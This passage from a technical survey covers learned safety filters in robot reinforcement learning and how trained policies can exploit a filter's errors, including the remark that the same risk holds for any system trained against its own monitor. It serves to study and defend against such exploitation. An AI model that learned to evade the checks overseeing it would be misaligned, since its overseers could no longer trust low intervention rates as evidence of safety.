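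In simulation, robots with this filter withstood pushes better than robots trained by PPO alone or with a learned one-step barrier. Compared with an existing fall predictor, the critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer falls, but raised more false alarms:

| Terrain | Predictor | Unsafe called safe | Safe called unsafe | Warning before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Receding-horizon critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps |
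| | Existing predictor | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps |
| Uneven | Receding-horizon critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps |
| | Existing predictor | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps |

These rates may be unreliable because the paper also gives the critic's overall accuracy on flat ground as 62%, while error rates of 8.0% and 7.4%, as the paper defines them, imply about 92%. The prediction horizon is also unclear, since the text recommends 25 steps, or half a second, but the list of settings gives 5.

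### Do exact gradients make exploitation worse?

Suppose a learned filter at the wall contains an error that lets sideways speed buy speed towards the wall. It enforces $u_1 \le 0.2 + 0.5\,u_2$, although the true limit is 0.2. The proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ then becomes $(0.56,\ 0.72)$, which is far too fast. The filter's Jacobian is

$$\nabla_u \Phi = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

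and turns the critic's gradient $(3,\ 1)$ into $(1,\ 2)$. With the correct filter, the policy would receive $(0,\ 1)$. From the first update, the exact gradient pushes the policy towards more sideways speed, partly because the error rewards it.

When the filter is part of the environment, the policy has to discover the filter's exploitable mistakes by trial and error. The robot moves the same way as it does when gradients flow through the filter, so the same behaviour earns the most reward. Gradients may therefore speed up the exploitation of a mistake without changing the policy that ideal training would reach. They also don't lead to every mistake, since an isolated pocket of wrongly accepted actions may have no slope leading to it. Random exploration can still land there.

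The experiments do not settle whether gradients should flow through an inaccurate, learned or trainable filter. On the line task, PPO exploited a permissive filter in every run even though no gradient passed through it, so stopping the gradient does not by itself prevent exploitation. Ju and colleagues did not test their method with the gradient stopped, and *FAITH* does not include a version with the gradient on.

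### Training the filter's own parameters

The risk changes when training can alter the filter itself. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes a CBF-QP trainable to keep it from braking earlier than necessary. The designer supplies the dynamics and the barrier function $h$, which stay fixed. Training adjusts the QP's target action, the weights in its cost, and positive multipliers $p$ on the barrier's gains, all of which may depend on what the robot observes.

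For the wall, the constraint becomes $\dot h \ge -p\,h$, which implies

$$h(t) \ \ge\ h(0)\,\exp\Big(-\int_0^t p\,ds\Big)$$

The right side stays positive for any finite $p$. A larger $p$ lets the robot approach faster and brake later, but it still can't pass through the wall. So the safety guarantee still holds after training if the dynamics and the barrier are correct, the robot starts in the safe set, the program always has a solution, and $p$ changes smoothly enough.

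The guarantee also assumes continuous control. With time steps of length $\Delta t$, a robot moving at the limit is $(1-p\,\Delta t)\,h$ from the wall after one step. If $\Delta t = 0.1$ and training raises $p$ to 12, a robot 0.2 from the wall moves 0.24 and hits it. Capping $p$ at $1/\Delta t$ prevents this, and it is easy to see in the log when $p$ climbs to the cap.

Robots that control acceleration need two conditions in sequence. The first, $\dot h + p_1 h \ge 0$, limits the approach speed. At a distance of 0.2 and an approach speed of 0.3, it holds with $p_1 = 2$ but fails if $p_1$ suddenly drops to 1. The full constraint includes the rate at which $p_1$ changes, but Xiao and colleagues set this term to zero in their robot navigation experiments, so the proof applies less directly to those tests.

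They trained the layer to imitate expert controllers. In a traffic-merging task, the gap between cars sometimes fell slightly below the required 1.8 seconds when the expert drove at that limit, because the filter acted only at intervals. In a navigation task, a fixed CBF filter kept the robot farther from an obstacle than the expert did, while the trainable one kept it close to the expert's path. When they enlarged the obstacle, the robot still avoided it with either filter, but not with a network that had no filter. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) extended the layer to systems such as cars, whose motion is not linear in the steering angle.

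*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which the robot gets stuck without violating a safety constraint. If a robot heads for a goal behind a round obstacle, the filter may cancel all of its forward motion and leave it standing in front of the obstacle. The log then shows constant corrections and a distance to the goal that stops shrinking.

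They train a linear controller together with the filter's gain and cost weights by differentiating through simulated trajectories. The barrier stays fixed and the gain positive, so the guarantee for the safe set still holds in continuous time. Each update also ensures that the controller would be stable without the filter. In an example with five obstacles, the initial design had three points that trapped nearby robots. After training, all the sampled trajectories reached the goal. All the examples use point robots on a plane with known dynamics.

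Cao and colleagues use a different filter, AutoSafe, which blends the proposal with the action $u_{\text{safe}}$ of a fixed safe controller:

$$\tilde u = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

The safety margin $m$ runs from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary. The sharpness $p$, which ranges from 1 to 25, is learned along with the policy. Halfway to the boundary, the safe controller's weight is 38% if $p = 1$ and almost zero if $p = 25$.

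The learned $p$ was higher when the task conflicted more with the safe controller, so training weakened the precaution where it reduced return. Safety depends on the parts that training cannot change: the monitor that computes $m$, the safe controller, and a rule that sets $\lambda = 1$ at the boundary. With these in place, AutoSafe had no violations on four simulated tasks. AdaLam, an earlier method that adjusts its blending weight for performance alone, averaged about 47,000 violations on a quadrotor task, though the number varied enormously between runs.

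In the logs, hard switching also disrupted learning. When a cart had to hold a position 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the safe controller's target, the intervention rate under hard switching stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's loss rose sharply. With blending, the safe controller's weight kept falling.

### Perception networks upstream of the filter

A filter often gets its distances from a network that processes camera images, and Xiao and colleagues explicitly allow such a network in front of their filter. If the network is trainable, the reward gradient can reach it through the filter's constraint. As in the earlier wall example, an update can then move the position estimate away from the wall, and the filter's own barrier value would still look safe.

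The logged distance estimates would become systematically larger than independent measurements, especially in states where the filter restricts the robot. The average perception error might barely change, because these states can be rare. It would fit the same pattern if the filter intervened less often while the robot got closer to obstacles.

No experiment covered here has shown this drift. Xiao and colleagues gave their filter the obstacle data directly and rewarded imitation rather than speed. The mechanism follows from the gradient, but its strength in practice is unknown, particularly if the perception network also has to match measured distances.

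Giving the filter a separate perception network does not have to reduce performance. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies filters whose compressed input makes some safe and unsafe situations look alike. A filter that rejects all the unsafe situations must also reject the safe ones that look like them. Of three designs, the one with a separate safety encoder refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

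### Should the filter stay an independent check?

Some designers would keep the filter out of training altogether. They assume that every filter has undiscovered errors, and that a policy trained without the filter makes unsafe proposals for reasons unrelated to those errors. The filter should then catch about the same share of unsafe proposals as it did in tests. A policy trained with the filter keeps whatever earns a high return, including unsafe actions that the filter lets through. Its remaining unsafe proposals would therefore be the ones the filter misses, and a low intervention rate would no longer be evidence of safety. The same concern applies to any system trained against the monitor meant to judge it.

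Suppose a policy trained without the filter proposes unsafe actions on 2% of steps and the filter misses 5% of them. Unsafe actions then occur on 0.1% of steps. If training with the filter cuts unsafe proposals to 0.2% of steps but the filter misses all of them, the rate of unsafe actions doubles to 0.2%, and the filter stops intervening. If the filter still misses only 5%, the rate falls to 0.01%. Which case applies depends on how strongly training selects for unsafe actions the filter misses.

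The assumption of unrelated errors may not hold even without joint training. A policy and a filter that learned in the same simulator, or depend on the same camera, can fail in the same situations. The selection effect also requires that unsafe actions earn higher reward. If the reward penalizes the violations that the filter misses, training discourages them.

The main reply is that a policy unaware of the filter keeps triggering it, a problem known as chattering that Oh and colleagues also cite. Each additional unsafe action the policy proposes is one more that the filter could miss, and adding the filter late also reduces return.

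*FAITH* supports this reply. When PPO trained without the filter's corrections, the safety rate with the filter on fell from 100% to 97.5% on the line task and to 98.4% on the driving task. The paper suggests that the policy's many unsafe proposals also made the filter harder to learn, so the experiment did not cleanly test a finished, independent filter. The independence argument is still a good reason to keep some filter out of training, but it need not be the one that corrects the robot.

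### Safeguards

Freezing the filter while the policy trains prevents the reward from loosening the filter. With the frozen filter from *FAITH*, new policies were also safe in 99.98% of runs on the line task. However, a frozen filter may be unreliable in states that only the new policy reaches. The designer can retrain it on safety data alone between rounds of policy training, and keep each version to trace a change in the log to a particular filter.

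If the filter must be differentiable, stop-gradients can protect its barrier, safety critic and perception network. Parameters that the designer wants to train, such as a gain, need fixed bounds. The policy can still find the filter's errors by trial and error, so the filter also needs a margin that grows when its predictions are poor. *When World Models Lie* does this by comparing predicted and observed states during operation and judging safety by the worst case within the recent range of error.

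A separate evaluation filter should differ from the training filter in its data, its model and, if possible, its sensors. It runs alongside the trained system and records which executed actions it would have rejected, but does not correct them. If such actions become more frequent while the training filter intervenes less, the policy may be exploiting the training filter's errors. The designer should not use the evaluation filter to choose between policies, because repeated selection would fit the policies to its errors as well.
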